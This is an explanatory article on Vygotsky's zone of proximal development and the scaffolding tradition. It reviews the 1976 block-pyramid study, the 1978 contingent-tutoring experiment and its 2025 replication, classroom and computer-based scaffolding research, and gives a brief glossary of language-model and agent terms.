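# The Zone of Proximal Development and Scaffolding in AI Tutoring and Multi-Agent Language Systems

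## What are the zone of proximal development and scaffolding?

The zone of proximal development is the distance between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with guidance or with more capable peers. Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, introduced the idea in the early 1930s. Scaffolding is temporary help, adjusted to the learner, that lets them do a task they could not do alone. The word took on that meaning in 1976, when the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross used it to describe how an adult helped young children build a wooden pyramid. Teachers have long used the two ideas together. AI researchers have borrowed both, some to design tutoring programs for students and others to describe how one AI system can train or assist another.

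### Vygotsky's definition and the two children

Vygotsky worked on the zone of proximal development in the last three years of his life and died in 1934 with the work unfinished. Most English-speaking readers know the idea from *Mind in Society* (Vygotsky, 1978), a selection of his writings published by four editors in the United States. It defines the zone as the gap between a child's actual level of development, "determined by independent problem solving", and the child's "potential development", which the child shows by solving problems "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". This is the standard definition, though scholars still dispute how fully it captures his meaning.

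Vygotsky explained the zone of proximal development with two ten-year-olds who both have a mental age of eight, meaning that alone they can solve the problems a typical eight-year-old can solve. An examiner giving an ordinary test would stop there and predict much the same school career for both. Vygotsky's examiner goes on to help them, perhaps by working through a solution and asking the child to repeat it, starting a solution and letting the child finish, or asking leading questions. With that help, the first child solves problems up to the level of a twelve-year-old, and the second only up to the level of a nine-year-old. The zone is the difference between the level a child reaches alone and the level the child reaches with help, so it is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

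The figures are best read as an illustration. In *Mind in Society*, the example opens with "suppose". *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development in Relation to Teaching* (Vygotsky, 2011), a lecture that appeared in English much later, presents the same pair as a case from Vygotsky's own studies, but near the end the abler child reaches only the ten-year-old level. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), both children have a mental age of seven, and with help one reaches nine and the other seven and a half.

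### Why he objected to testing only unaided ability

Vygotsky criticized the way schools used mental tests. Alfred Binet and other pioneers of testing assumed that a child's mind had to mature before teaching could do any good, so they looked for the earliest age at which a child was ready for a subject. They counted only what the child solved alone. If the examiner had asked a leading question or a classmate had helped, they considered the answer worthless as a measure of the child.

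Vygotsky thought this discarded the most useful evidence. A test of unaided ability measures what has already matured, but a teacher needs to know what is maturing now. He called the finished abilities the "fruits" of development and the half-formed ones its "buds", and in the lecture he pitied the gardener who can judge plants only at harvest.

Psychologists ignored assisted answers because they regarded imitation as mechanical. They assumed that anyone can copy anything, so a copied solution reveals nothing about the person who copied it. Vygotsky's theory rests largely on his reply that people can imitate only what lies near their own ability. Someone stuck on an arithmetic problem may grasp it at once when the teacher works it on the blackboard, but could watch a proof in higher mathematics any number of times and get nothing from it. If he is right, the kinds of help that work for a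 child reveal something about that child, and two children who benefit very differently from the same demonstration are at different points in their development. Based on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees, Vygotsky held that apes can imitate only the kinds of solutions they could find alone, and concluded that, unlike humans, they have no zone of proximal development.

The zone of proximal development rests on Vygotsky's theory that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and later inside the child. Speech, for example, begins as a way of talking to others and only later becomes a means of thinking. On this view, what a child can do with help is an early form of the ability itself, and Vygotsky expected that the child would soon be able to do it alone.

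The idea also changed what Vygotsky wanted from teaching. He wrote that lessons pitched at a child's tested level aim at "yesterday's development", and that the only "good learning" is "that which is in advance of development". He pointed to special schools for children with intellectual disabilities. Because tests had found these children weak at abstract thinking, the schools taught them entirely through concrete, look-and-do methods, which entrenched the weakness. But lessons can also be too far ahead, so a child who cannot read learns little in a class of readers. In the lecture, Vygotsky put the best distance at about two years, meaning that a child with a mental age of eight should sit in a class whose work suits a mental age of ten.

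Vygotsky cited the American psychologist Dorothea McCarthy, who found that children aged five to seven could do alone what children aged three to five could do only with guidance. This shows the order in which abilities develop, but not that guidance caused them to develop. His stronger claim came from sorting pupils both by IQ and by the size of their zone, counting more than three years as large and less than two as small. He reported that pupils with similar zones were more alike in their progress at school than pupils with similar IQs. He said the study was on "a massive scale", but his lecture gives no scores or number of pupils, so readers cannot check the result.

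### The block study of 1976

Vygotsky said little about what a helper should do. His examples of help (a demonstration, a started solution, a leading question) take up a sentence or two. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) gives a much fuller account, based on watching one adult tutor work with 30 children aged three, four and five. Each child had to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks that fit together, a task too hard for most of them to do alone.

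The tutor's policy was to let the children do as much as they could for themselves. She offered words first and stepped in with her hands only when words failed, so what she did next depended largely on each child's successes and failures. She had to keep in mind both the finished pyramid and the child's own idea of how it went together, which could be quite different. Wood and colleagues also held that "comprehension of the solution must precede production", so a child who cannot recognise a correctly joined pair of blocks cannot use advice on how to make one.

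The amount of help the children needed fell steeply with age. The figures come from Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, an unsigned set of student notes on the paper. A correct pyramid took 15 acts of joining blocks. The table shows the share of those acts that children managed with no help, then how often the tutor's two ways of helping worked.

| Age | Joins made without help | Showing succeeded | Telling succeeded |
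|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 | more than 75% | 80% | 57% |

The three-year-olds also rejected 11 of the tutor's suggestions, mostly spoken ones, while the older children rejected almost none. So a good part of the tutor's work with the youngest was keeping them at the task.

Showing had a higher success rate than telling at every age. The notes cite this as support for discovery learning over direct tuition, which is odd, since showing is the more directive of the two. The percentages also don't prove that showing is the better method, because the tutor told first and showed when telling had not worked. A child who watched a demonstration had often just heard a hint about the same step.

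The three psychologists used these sessions to draw up a list of six things a tutor does. The wording follows the University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles*, which takes the list from a 1990 book by the psychologist Barbara Rogoff. The examples show how a tutor might do each one with the blocks.

1. Recruiting the child's interest in the task as the tutor sees it. A three-year-old would rather throw the blocks about, so the tutor joins two of them and asks for another one like it.
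2. Reducing the number of steps, so that the child can manage what is left and can tell when a piece is right. The tutor clears away most of the blocks and leaves four, two of which fit together.
3. Keeping the child after the goal. A child who has made one good pair may be happy to play with it, and the tutor asks where it goes on the pyramid.
4. Marking the critical features, meaning the differences between what the child has made and what the solution requires. The tutor puts the child's crooked pair next to a sound one and points to the gap.
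5. Controlling frustration and risk. When a pair falls apart for the third time, the tutor says that this is a tricky one and holds one block still.
6. Demonstrating an idealized version of the act. The child has been pushing two blocks together the wrong way round, and the tutor does the same join slowly and correctly for the child to copy.

These overlap, since a demonstration can also help a child who is close to tears, and the list has varied. By 2002 Wood himself was using a list of seven that included removing distractions and reminding.

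The 1976 study observed tutoring but did not test it. It had one tutor and no comparison group of children taught another way or left without a tutor. The five-year-olds needed less help than the three-year-olds, but five-year-olds are better with blocks anyway, and the design could not show that the tutor's methods taught the children more than other methods would have. Hendrick makes the same point in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, which calls the paper descriptive. An experimental test followed two years later, with 32 children.

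### How the help adjusts, and how it ends

Contingency means adjusting help to what the learner has just shown they can or cannot do. Under the contingent shift rule, a tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. Suppose a tutor tells a child to find the block that fits on top, and the child picks the wrong one. The tutor then gives more help, perhaps by pointing to the right block. If the child places it correctly, the tutor helps less with the next block and may say nothing at all.

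Fading means withdrawing help as the learner becomes able to do without it. Contingent help can rise or fall from minute to minute, while fading is a gradual decline that should appear over a whole lesson or year. Its purpose is to transfer responsibility for the task from the tutor to the learner, including the mental work as well as the hand movements. At first the tutor remembers the goal, notices mistakes and picks the next step, and by the end the learner should be doing all of this. Maybin, Mercer and Stierer (1992), in *"Scaffolding" Learning in the Classroom*, quote Bruner's description of the tutor as "a vicarious form of consciousness" for the learner until the learner can master their own actions.

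A tutor can fade support without any transfer taking place. The test for transfer is unassisted performance, meaning how well the learner does once the help is gone.

In *The Why?*, a 2002 talk to reading teachers, Wood described a case that shows all of this in a few minutes. Two six-year-olds had to decide whether a ten-pence coin and some pennies were enough to buy things. The girl knew that she could start at ten and count on. The boy counted the coin as one, reached 14 and said they could not afford an eraser at 18 pence. The girl picked up the coin, said "this is 10", and counted on slowly to 18, explaining that the others were pennies. Then she stopped. When the adult asked the boy to count, he started at ten and got to 18 by himself. The next day the researchers gave him a range of similar problems to solve alone, and he had mastered the idea.

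This was a single pair of children, and the researchers had picked children who were close to discovering counting-on, so the boy might have learned it within the week without the girl's help. Other children in the study knew the task as well as she did but could not give useful help. Wood thought one of the hardest parts of tutoring was holding back. Suggesting an action makes a tutor want to do it, and the tutor has to resist that urge, staying "mute and inactive" long enough to see whether the learner can manage.

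### The AI terms

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. The input text is called the prompt, and it can include a question, instructions ("give hints, never the answer"), worked examples, and the whole conversation so far.

A model's output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. During training, a program runs the model on many examples or tasks and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make better output more likely. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so a hint in a prompt may help a model solve a problem without changing the model. If the next conversation lacks the hint, the model is no better at the problem than it was before. Help during training can have a lasting effect because it changes the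 weights.

An agent is a language model set up to act over several steps, often with tools and memory. The model generates a request, such as to search the web or run code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then generates its next step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages while working on a task. For example, one agent might write a program while another checks it for mistakes and sends back comments.

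## Are the zone and scaffolding the same idea?

Many teachers believe that scaffolding was Vygotsky's idea. In *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, Hardman (2026) asked 30 working teachers in South Africa (39 according to the abstract) how children learn. Almost all had studied Vygotsky during their training, and one answered, "Children learn through step-by-step help. Vygotsky calls this scaffolding." The term comes from Wood, Bruner and Ross, whose 1976 paper did not cite Vygotsky.

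On the usual view, the zone marks where a learner needs help, and scaffolding is the help to give there. Many Vygotsky specialists reject this because they think he was writing about something larger and slower than getting through a task with assistance.

### Chaiklin's three assumptions

In *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction* (2003), the psychologist Seth Chaiklin argued that three common assumptions about the zone do not fit Vygotsky's texts. These are that the zone applies to learning any skill, that it depends on a more competent helper, and that it is a property of the learner that makes learning easy when a teacher aims at it.

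His argument depends on what Vygotsky meant by development. In *The Problem of Age*, written between 1932 and 1934, Vygotsky divided childhood into periods: infancy, early childhood (one to three), preschool age (three to seven), school age (eight to twelve) and puberty (fourteen to eighteen), with a short crisis between each period and the next. A child moves to the next period when new mental functions form and change how the older ones work together, not by collecting skills. Functions that have started but not finished forming are the "maturing functions", and Vygotsky gave children help during testing to find them.

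At school age, one maturing function is deliberate control of one's own thinking. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky gives the example of a young Russian child who says "Moskva" (Moscow) easily but struggles to make the sound "sk" on purpose when someone asks for it alone. Learning to write requires this deliberate control, because the child has to break a word into its sounds before spelling it. Grammar lessons require similar control over sentences. A child who gains this control through writing can use it in other subjects too.

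This is why Chaiklin denied that the zone applies to every skill. Vygotsky separated school subjects like writing from specialised skills such as typing or riding a bicycle. A coach may help someone type much faster, but typing relies on attention, memory and finger control that the person already had, so they have learned a skill without developing in Vygotsky's sense.

Veresov (2017), in *ZBR and ZPD*, who admires Chaiklin's article, finds the same point in the definition of the zone. He reads the zone as a distance between two levels of a child's mental functions, not between easier and harder tasks. The examiner uses tasks to find those levels, but the levels don't depend on the tasks. Veresov blames the 1978 English translation for hiding this. Its phrase "determined by independent problem solving" could mean either that the problems reveal the child's level or that they cause it, while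 the Russian allows only the first meaning. But most English readers would probably take "determined by" to mean "measured by", so the ambiguity seems fairly harmless.

The assumption about a competent helper has better support in the text, because the definition mentions adults and more capable peers. Chaiklin replied that what matters is what the help means for this child's development, not the helper's competence. An expert can get a learner to copy something the learner does not understand. *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic* (Poehner and Lantolf, 2021) gives the example of a person with no musical training who reproduces a conductor's arm movements perfectly but still could not lead an orchestra. Vygotsky also wrote, as Veresov mentions, that play creates a zone. He did not explain how, but children often play with no expert present.

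Chaiklin argued against treating the zone as a property of the learner by distinguishing an objective zone from a subjective one. The objective zone is the set of functions that children of a given age in a given society have to form to reach the next period of development, and it is the same for all of them. The subjective zone is how far one child has developed those functions. The zone therefore depends partly on what a society expects of its children. For example, a child who starts school at seven meets demands that a child without a school may not.

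Translation caused more confusion on this point. Poehner and Lantolf compare the 1978 translation, which uses "potential development", with a 2011 version that uses "possible development". "Potential" suggests an aptitude already inside the child, while "possible" suggests only what might come next. Learning in the zone can also be difficult. Vygotsky described the transitions between periods of development as crises, and Hardman calls the zone "conflictual" because the child has to leave a familiar way of thinking for one that does not work yet.

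Some of Vygotsky's own passages, read alone, fairly support the popular view that the zone is about tasks. He illustrated the zone with children solving ordinary test problems, measured it in years of mental age, and wrote that what a child can do in cooperation today, the child can do alone tomorrow. Chaiklin's case is stronger if one reads these passages alongside Vygotsky's work on age periods, though Chaiklin thought the zone had a modest place even there. Veresov quotes him as writing that it is "not a main or central concept in Vygotsky's theory of child development".

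Chaiklin proposed keeping the term "zone of proximal development" for work based on a theory of development, and using "assisted instruction" or "scaffolding" for other research on assisted learning, which he did not object to.

### The case that they are different

If Chaiklin is right, scaffolding cannot be the same as the zone, because scaffolding starts from a task. Xi and Lantolf (2021), in *Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development*, draw this conclusion and argue that any similarity is "at best partial and at worst superficial". They accept that the zone can include the kind of interaction that writers on scaffolding describe, but they also see it as the activity in which teaching leads development and as the key to Vygotsky's research method. In their view, equating the two therefore adds nothing to his theory and may weaken it. The distinction matters a good deal to people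 who want to build on the theory, but much less to a teacher who only wants to know how to help.

A more practical difference is duration. Margolis (2020), in *Zone of Proximal Development, Scaffolding and Teaching Practice*, points out that scaffolding lasts until a task is solved, while a zone lasts until the child's functions mature. Hardman's example is a teacher who scaffolds the alphabet by teaching first-graders the alphabet song. Children can learn the song by rote, but learning to read for meaning takes three or four years.

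The example is a little unfair, since it compares an easy thing with a hard one. A teacher could scaffold reading comprehension too, and fade the help over a year. From the start, scaffolding was also meant to do more than get a task finished. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) notes that builders need the same scaffolding again for every similar building, whereas Wood, Bruner and Ross expected a child to need less help with the same task each time. They cared more about the child's understanding of the task than about the finished pyramid. So the gap in time is real, but partly a matter of degree.

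Poehner and Lantolf associate scaffolding with engineering, in which an expert who already knows how to do the task acts on the learner. Vygotsky preferred the image of gardening, in which the gardener first has to look at what each plant has in bud. They complain that as the word scaffolding spread, writers paid less attention to how a helper decides what support to give, and when to give none. This criticism is fair for much of the later usage, but it fits the tutor in the 1976 study poorly, because she chose her help by watching each child.

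Jaan Valsiner and René van der Veer, two historians of Vygotsky's work, argued in 1993 that the zone describes a "mere transposition" of what two people do together into one person's head, which leaves no room for the learner to create anything new. Critics make much the same complaint about scaffolding. Valsiner and van der Veer also saw a paradox in the zone, since nobody can observe an ability that does not exist yet, and a prediction about it can only be checked afterwards.

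Poehner and Lantolf think a helper can get some idea of how a learner will develop by watching what kind of help the learner needs. They build on Aljaafreh, who tutored three learners of English as they corrected their own essays. He ranked his help from 0 (asking the learner to look for mistakes before the session) to 12 (showing the correct form). Some learners who had found no mistakes alone spotted one as soon as they sat down beside him, before he had spoken. A learner who needs only a hint is further along than one who needs a full explanation, even if both still make the mistake when they write alone. So a shift towards less explicit help can show that an ability is forming before the learner's unaided work improves.

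This is the most useful idea in the dispute, though it rests on very little evidence. Aljaafreh studied three learners, and Poehner and Lantolf present it as a proposal. It also gives the critics of scaffolding less support than they might like, because a good scaffolder does something close to ranking help from slight to explicit and watching it decline.

### How the two ideas came together

Roy Pea joined Bruner's laboratory at Oxford as a doctoral student around 1975. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004), he recalls that the group was mostly trying to explain how babies learn to talk. Bruner thought that simple routines, such as peekaboo, limit what a word could mean and so help a baby learn to use it. Nobody had designed these everyday routines between mothers and babies as lessons. The group did read Vygotsky, and Bruner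 had written the introduction to the first English translation of *Thought and Language* in 1962.

Pea credits *Mind in Society* with making the zone widely known among Western psychologists after 1978. The book appeared as American psychologists were coming to doubt that mental capacity is fixed. Stone traces the first explicit link between the zone and scaffolding to the education researcher Courtney Cazden in 1979. She compared the language games parents play with small children to classroom question-and-answer routines, and argued that both are temporary supports. Bruner and Wood later accepted the link in their own books.

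According to Stone, researchers gained a lot from linking the two ideas because the zone gave them a way to think about adult help and the 1976 study gave them something to measure. He describes a study by Hodapp, Goldfield and Boyatzis (1984), who filmed 17 mothers playing turn-taking games with their babies every month while the babies were 8 to 16 months old. The mothers gave less support as the babies improved. The babies could find a hidden mother during the game at least a month before they showed the same skill in a less interactive test. Vygotsky would predict this order, but it does not prove that the game taught them the skill.

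According to Pea, software designers could justify calling a tool a helper because Vygotsky drew no sharp line between everyday interaction and designed teaching, seeing both as products of a culture. In the 1980s, Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave young writers cards printed with sentence openings, to use for a while and then do without. Programs with similar prompts soon followed. Pea therefore separates a social side of support, where a person responds to the learner's needs at that moment, from a technological side, which consists of designed objects. The cards belong to the technological side and cannot detect whether a child still needs them.

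Pea worried that the word "scaffolding" had come to cover almost any practice that improves performance. Margolis makes a similar complaint about the zone. He lists five YouTube explainer videos that together had more than a million views by June 2020, and finds that most such videos reduce the idea to helping a child who is stuck.

But Margolis also defends scaffolding. Neither Vygotsky nor his followers gave teachers a clear account of what to do, and Margolis thinks this is the main reason most attempts to base schooling on the zone have failed. Work on scaffolding gave teachers a list of means, such as hints, modelling and questions, and a list of purposes for using them. He calls scaffolding a "Trojan horse" that carried the idea of development into traditional schools.

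### Did Vygotsky or Luria ever use the word?

Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria used the term "scaffolding" in a book the two men published in 1930, although Stone wrote that neither of them had used it. In his chapter, *The Child and his Behavior*, Luria described a child learning to walk by holding on to a bed, a chair or an adult's hand. He wrote that the child's walking is still surrounded by "the scaffolding of those external tools with which it was created". The child soon walks steadily and stops using these supports.

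The authorship of the passage has caused confusion. In *Thank you to Peter*, an exchange on an email list for Vygotsky scholars, Smagorinsky (2018) passed on van der Veer's view that Vygotsky wrote it. Packer (2018) replied that Luria wrote the chapter, and the 1992 English edition also credits him. An undated message to the list, *The True Origins of Scaffolding*, claims that Vygotsky used the word only for actual building work. But Shvarts and Bakker (2019), in *The early history of the scaffolding metaphor*, found the metaphor in Vygotsky's notebooks and in the work of Luria and Nikolai Bernstein, a Soviet physiologist who studied movement.

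Luria used the word "scaffolding" in print, and Vygotsky used it in his notes. Smagorinsky thinks the 1930 idea is very different from Bruner's, because no adult designs the support and the child simply uses whatever is within reach. That is mostly right, although one of the things within reach is an adult's hand. Another Soviet term did get into the 1976 paper. Wood, Bruner and Ross called simplifying a task "reduction in degrees of freedom", a concept Margolis credits to Bernstein.

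### What a designer who cites Vygotsky has to add

Someone designing a tutor can use scaffolding without deciding whether it is the same idea as the zone. If the aim is for students to add fractions, the 1976 account of scaffolding is a good enough starting point, and citing Vygotsky adds little except prestige.

The simple reading looks only at the task. A designer who claims to work in the zone must also name an ability that is forming. With fractions, this might be planning several steps ahead and checking them, and there should be some reason to think that students of this age are just beginning to do that. The designer also needs to know what earlier social and cultural experience the students bring. Smagorinsky and Luis Moll, who studied the schooling of migrant children in the United States, both stress that this experience affects what a child can take from a teacher's help.

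The designer would then have to record how explicit each piece of help was, as Aljaafreh did, and watch over months for a shift from worked steps to slight hints. One early measurement of the zone would not be enough. Van der Veer and Valsiner describe a four-year-old who solves problems at a mental age of four and a half alone and seven with help. Vygotsky's method implies that the child will reach the higher level alone in two and a half years. But adults will keep teaching the child during that time, so by age five the child may already be solving harder problems with help than anyone predicted.

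The last thing to add is a test, taken without help, on problems the tutor never covered. If students improve only at fractions, the designer has shown that the teaching worked. To show development in Vygotsky's sense, the designer would also have to find students doing the planning and checking in other work.

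## Does adjusting help to a learner's successes and failures improve learning?

In the mid-1970s David Wood watched mothers teach their young children to build a wooden pyramid. Children whose mothers only demonstrated or only talked achieved little when they then tried to build it alone. The children who learned most had mothers who followed the contingent shift rule, giving more help after a failure and less after a success.

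This is weak evidence that the rule works. A child who is good with blocks gives a mother many chances to step back, so a capable child may prompt contingent teaching and then build the pyramid well for other reasons. To test whether the teaching helps, a researcher has to assign children to different kinds of teaching and then watch them all work alone.

It is reasonable to expect the rule to help. A learner has too much to work out at once if they get too little help, and if they get too much, they listen to things they already know and have nothing left to do. A tutor who follows the rule should spend most of the lesson between these extremes.

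### The 1978 experiment

Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton published their test of the rule in 1978. It had 32 children, eight in each of four groups. Every child had a lesson on the pyramid and then tried to build it alone. The groups differed in how the tutor taught:

- Demonstration: the tutor showed the child what to do.
- Verbal instruction: the tutor only talked.
- Swing: the tutor alternated between the least help, a vague spoken clue, and the most, a demonstration.
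- Contingent instruction: the tutor followed the contingent shift rule, using the steps in between as well.

In his 2002 talk, Wood described those steps as a scale of five levels. The examples show how they might go with the blocks.

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a general spoken prompt | "You have a go" |
| 2 | Suggests a specific next step | "Why don't you find the next biggest blocks?" |
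| 3 | Suggests a step and points | Asks for the next biggest block and points towards it |
| 4 | Narrows the choice | Holds out two blocks and asks which one fits |
| 5 | Demonstrates | Joins the blocks while the child watches |

When a Level 2 suggestion fails, the tutor moves at once to Level 3. If that works, the tutor drops back to Level 1 or 2 the next time the same difficulty comes up. Wood said that tutors rarely do this by instinct. They tend to repeat what they have just said in more detail, which makes it harder to follow.

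The children in the contingent group did far better than the others when they worked alone. Hendrick gives effect sizes of 3.25 to 5.69, meaning that the groups' averages differed by that many standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. For comparison, men and women differ in height by about two standard deviations, and a gain of half of one is a good result for a teaching method. On the lowest of the 1978 figures, the average child in the contingent group would beat more than 99 in 100 children in the group it was compared with, which should have made people suspicious of the results.

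By 2002 Wood could point to about 20 studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring, which he called "pretty good confirming evidence". However, Utrecht University's *Dr. Nienke Smit*, a staff page describing the project that later repeated the experiment, lists only two experiments that tested the same idea face to face, both with older children working on maths or science problems. Both favoured contingent help but were too small to estimate its benefit precisely. Meanwhile, the Dutch school inspectorate had made adaptive instruction, meaning teaching that fits the student's understanding, one of the standards by which it judges teachers every year.

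### The replication

Nobody directly repeated the 1978 experiment for more than 40 years. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of teaching, about 71 to each, using the same block puzzle and instructions. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Hendrick adds that they worked at 26 sites with several trained tutors, and that the people who scored the children's building did not know how each child had been taught.

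The new experiment matched the 1978 one in most respects. The lessons took about as long, and the tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978. According to Hendrick, the demonstration, verbal and swing groups also performed much like the same groups in 1978.

Smit and colleagues found no advantage for contingent help in the children's achievement, efficiency or independence when they built alone.

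The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, in this case that contingent help makes a difference and that it makes none. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference may only mean that the study was too small, but a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no difference. Hendrick reports that the Bayes factors in this study strongly supported no difference.

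A small benefit is still possible. Comparing two groups of about 71 children gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but would usually miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Bayes factors do not solve this problem, since scores would be almost the same with a tiny benefit as with none. The replication therefore rules out anything like the 1978 effect and makes a moderate one unlikely.

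All the children in both experiments had a tutor, so the replication cannot show how much any of the four kinds of teaching helped compared with no teaching. It gives no reason to think that tutoring itself is useless.

Tutors followed the rule about 70% of the time in both experiments, so their errors can't explain why the results differ, but neither experiment tested contingent help done accurately. The tutor has to remember how much help they gave last time, judge whether it worked and choose the next move, all while a three-year-old is reaching for the wrong block. Wood called this "very, very difficult". Software can easily keep track of past help, which is one reason people have built the rule into tutoring programs.

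In *Is it Instruction or Feedback*, a student thesis at Utrecht, Marinus (2024) tested another possibility, that what matters is how much feedback a child gets during the lesson. Marinus watched videos of 80 of the children from the replication. The kind of teaching changed the amount of feedback, but the amount of feedback had no significant effect on how well the children then built. The thesis does not count as a second replication because it used children from the first.

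### Why the results differ

The most popular explanation is chance. With only eight children in a group, a few unusually keen ones can shift the average a lot. A small study that finds a modest benefit significant must also overstate it, because two groups of eight have to differ by more than a full standard deviation to reach significance on a standard test.

Hendrick thinks something like this happened in 1978. The eight children in the original contingent group attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication, perhaps just because they were more confident or more willing to try.

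But chance alone is a poor explanation for an effect this large. If contingent help made no difference, a gap of 3.25 standard deviations between two groups of eight would occur less than once in ten thousand experiments, by a standard test. Chance can easily make a benefit of 0.3 look like 1.3, but it would very rarely produce a gap this large from no benefit. Something else probably differed about the contingent lessons in 1978. A tutor who expects one group to do best may be warmer or more encouraging with those children, which would also fit with how often they tried. Or someone may have scored them generously. These are guesses, but the replication had better protection against both, because it used several tutors and its scorers did not know which group a child was in.

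Smit suspects that attention contributed to the result. She told Hendrick that the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones, that their language ability varied widely and that many children lost attention. Contingent teaching only works if the child keeps acting, because the tutor responds to what the child does. Wood, replying to Smit, wrote that "the ecology of infants has changed a lot these days", but he still thought preschoolers should be able to learn the task.

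If three-year-olds now concentrate less than they did in 1978, though, all four groups should have done worse, and three of them did not. The idea could still hold if contingent lessons demand more attention than demonstrations do, which is possible because a child can stop paying attention during a demonstration and still see the end of it. If so, contingent help should work better for the older and more attentive children, which researchers could test. Smit is now working on a project that will test whether training teachers to increase joint attention with their students improves learning.

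A third explanation is that the rule is too mechanical. Hendrick asks what a tutor should count as a failure. Some children in the replication were shy and did not start. Others asked for more help straight after getting some, because they wanted to finish the pyramid and did not care about doing it independently. The scale of help is also questionable. It ranks pointing at a block above verbal instruction, but a tutor who talks a child through every movement may be taking more control than one who points. Wood had also noticed that it is unclear whether a child has failed if the tutor suggests one step and the child does a different but useful one. He thought the tutor should follow the child, but admitted that changing one's aim in the middle of a lesson is hard.

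These are good reasons to doubt that the rule describes good teaching. But they do not explain why the results changed, because the 1978 tutors followed the same rule and that study reported a very large benefit. The replication also did not compare different ways of timing help, so it cannot show that better timing would have worked.

The simplest explanation is that the 1978 figures were wrong, through some mix of luck and bias, and that the rule has little or no benefit for three-year-olds building this pyramid. Smit does not reject scaffolding, but she says in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that it "doesn't work as well as was believed", and that teachers received it as a simple step-by-step plan when it depends on timing and on how much help to give.

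### Wood's doubts about when to step in

Wood had reached a similar view about timing by 2002. He separated three things that a contingent tutor has to adjust: how much help to give, what to work on next, and whether and when to intervene. The contingent shift rule covers only the first. He said about the timing of help, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore." He did not believe anyone could say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

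David Wood ran into the problem of when to step in while trying to write tutoring software. The commercial programs he looked at waited for a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts, and he could not find a better number. So he and Heather Wood wrote a program that offered help only when a student asked for it.

Wood described research showing that children who know less about a subject tend to be less likely to ask for help when they are in trouble and less able to use the help they get. A program that gives help only when students ask for it may therefore do the least for those who need it most.

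Wood also conceded that highly contingent tutoring is "an ideal that is almost impossible to achieve in practice", and that some children make excellent progress with tutors who come nowhere near it. He thought contingency mattered mainly for struggling learners. If so, a group average could hide a real benefit for the weaker children. This is a fair objection to many experiments, but it does little to defend the 1978 result. In the 1976 study, three-year-olds made only about a tenth of their joins without help, so nearly every child in the replication was probably struggling.

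### Contingent help in a classroom

A teacher with 30 pupils can't respond to every move each of them makes, so the timing of help depends partly on how long each group must wait. Dutch researchers studied this in an experiment published in 2015, with 30 social studies teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15. The pupils worked in groups of about four on a five-lesson project about the European Union. Seventeen of the teachers also took a course in contingent teaching, where they practised finding out what pupils understood before helping them. A researcher filmed their lessons and went through clips with them on the same day.

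The researchers measured contingency from recordings of the teachers talking with groups. They looked at each three-turn exchange, in which the teacher spoke, a pupil answered and the teacher spoke again. They counted an exchange as contingent if the teacher took more control after an answer that showed poor understanding, or less control after one that showed good understanding.

The course changed how the teachers taught. The trained teachers' share of contingent runs rose from about 50% to about 80%, while the other teachers stayed between 30% and 40%. But the trained teachers also got round the room more slowly, because finding out what pupils understand takes time. The time their groups worked alone between visits rose from about five minutes at the start of the project to about ten by the end. In the other classes it stayed just under four.

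The course had changed both how contingent teachers were and how long groups worked alone, so the researchers could not tell which mattered by simply comparing trained and untrained teachers. Instead, they related pupils' progress to both factors. Pupils with more contingent teachers did not gain more on either of the two learning tests.

After the researchers adjusted for how hard pupils said they had worked, gains on the multiple-choice test depended on how long groups worked alone at a time. Pupils gained more with less contingent teachers when these spells were short, and more with highly contingent teachers when they were long. The researchers suggested that badly fitted help leaves pupils with a shallow understanding, so they soon need the teacher again. That does little harm if the teacher comes back in four minutes. Well-fitted help may let a group work alone for longer.

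The evidence for this idea is thin, though it might apply as much to a student using a tutoring program at home as to a classroom. The pattern did not appear on the other test, which asked pupils to explain which of three concepts was the odd one out. It also depended on statistically adjusting for pupils' effort, which was itself affected by the kind of help they got. If effort also affects scores, this adjustment can hide part of the help's effect or create a pattern that would not otherwise be there. The researchers also did not assign classes to long or short spells of working without the teacher, so teachers who left groups for longer may have differed in other ways.

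The clearest result in favour of contingency was that pupils with more contingent teachers said they appreciated the help slightly more, regardless of how long they had worked alone.

### Does support have to change at all?

Researchers can study this question on a larger scale with computer-based scaffolding, because many programs give students the same prompts throughout, while others add or remove support as they go. Brian Belland and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*, combined 144 experiments with students from primary school to adult education. Computer-based scaffolding raised students' results by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 68th percentile.

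The benefit was about the same whether or not the support changed over time. When it did change, the trigger, such as the student's performance or a fixed schedule, made no clear difference.

This comparison is between experiments, so other differences between the programs could hide a real advantage. For example, programs that fade their support may also teach harder material or run for longer. Programs that adjust badly would also count as adjusting. Still, if changing the support were what makes scaffolding work, some sign of it should appear across 144 experiments.

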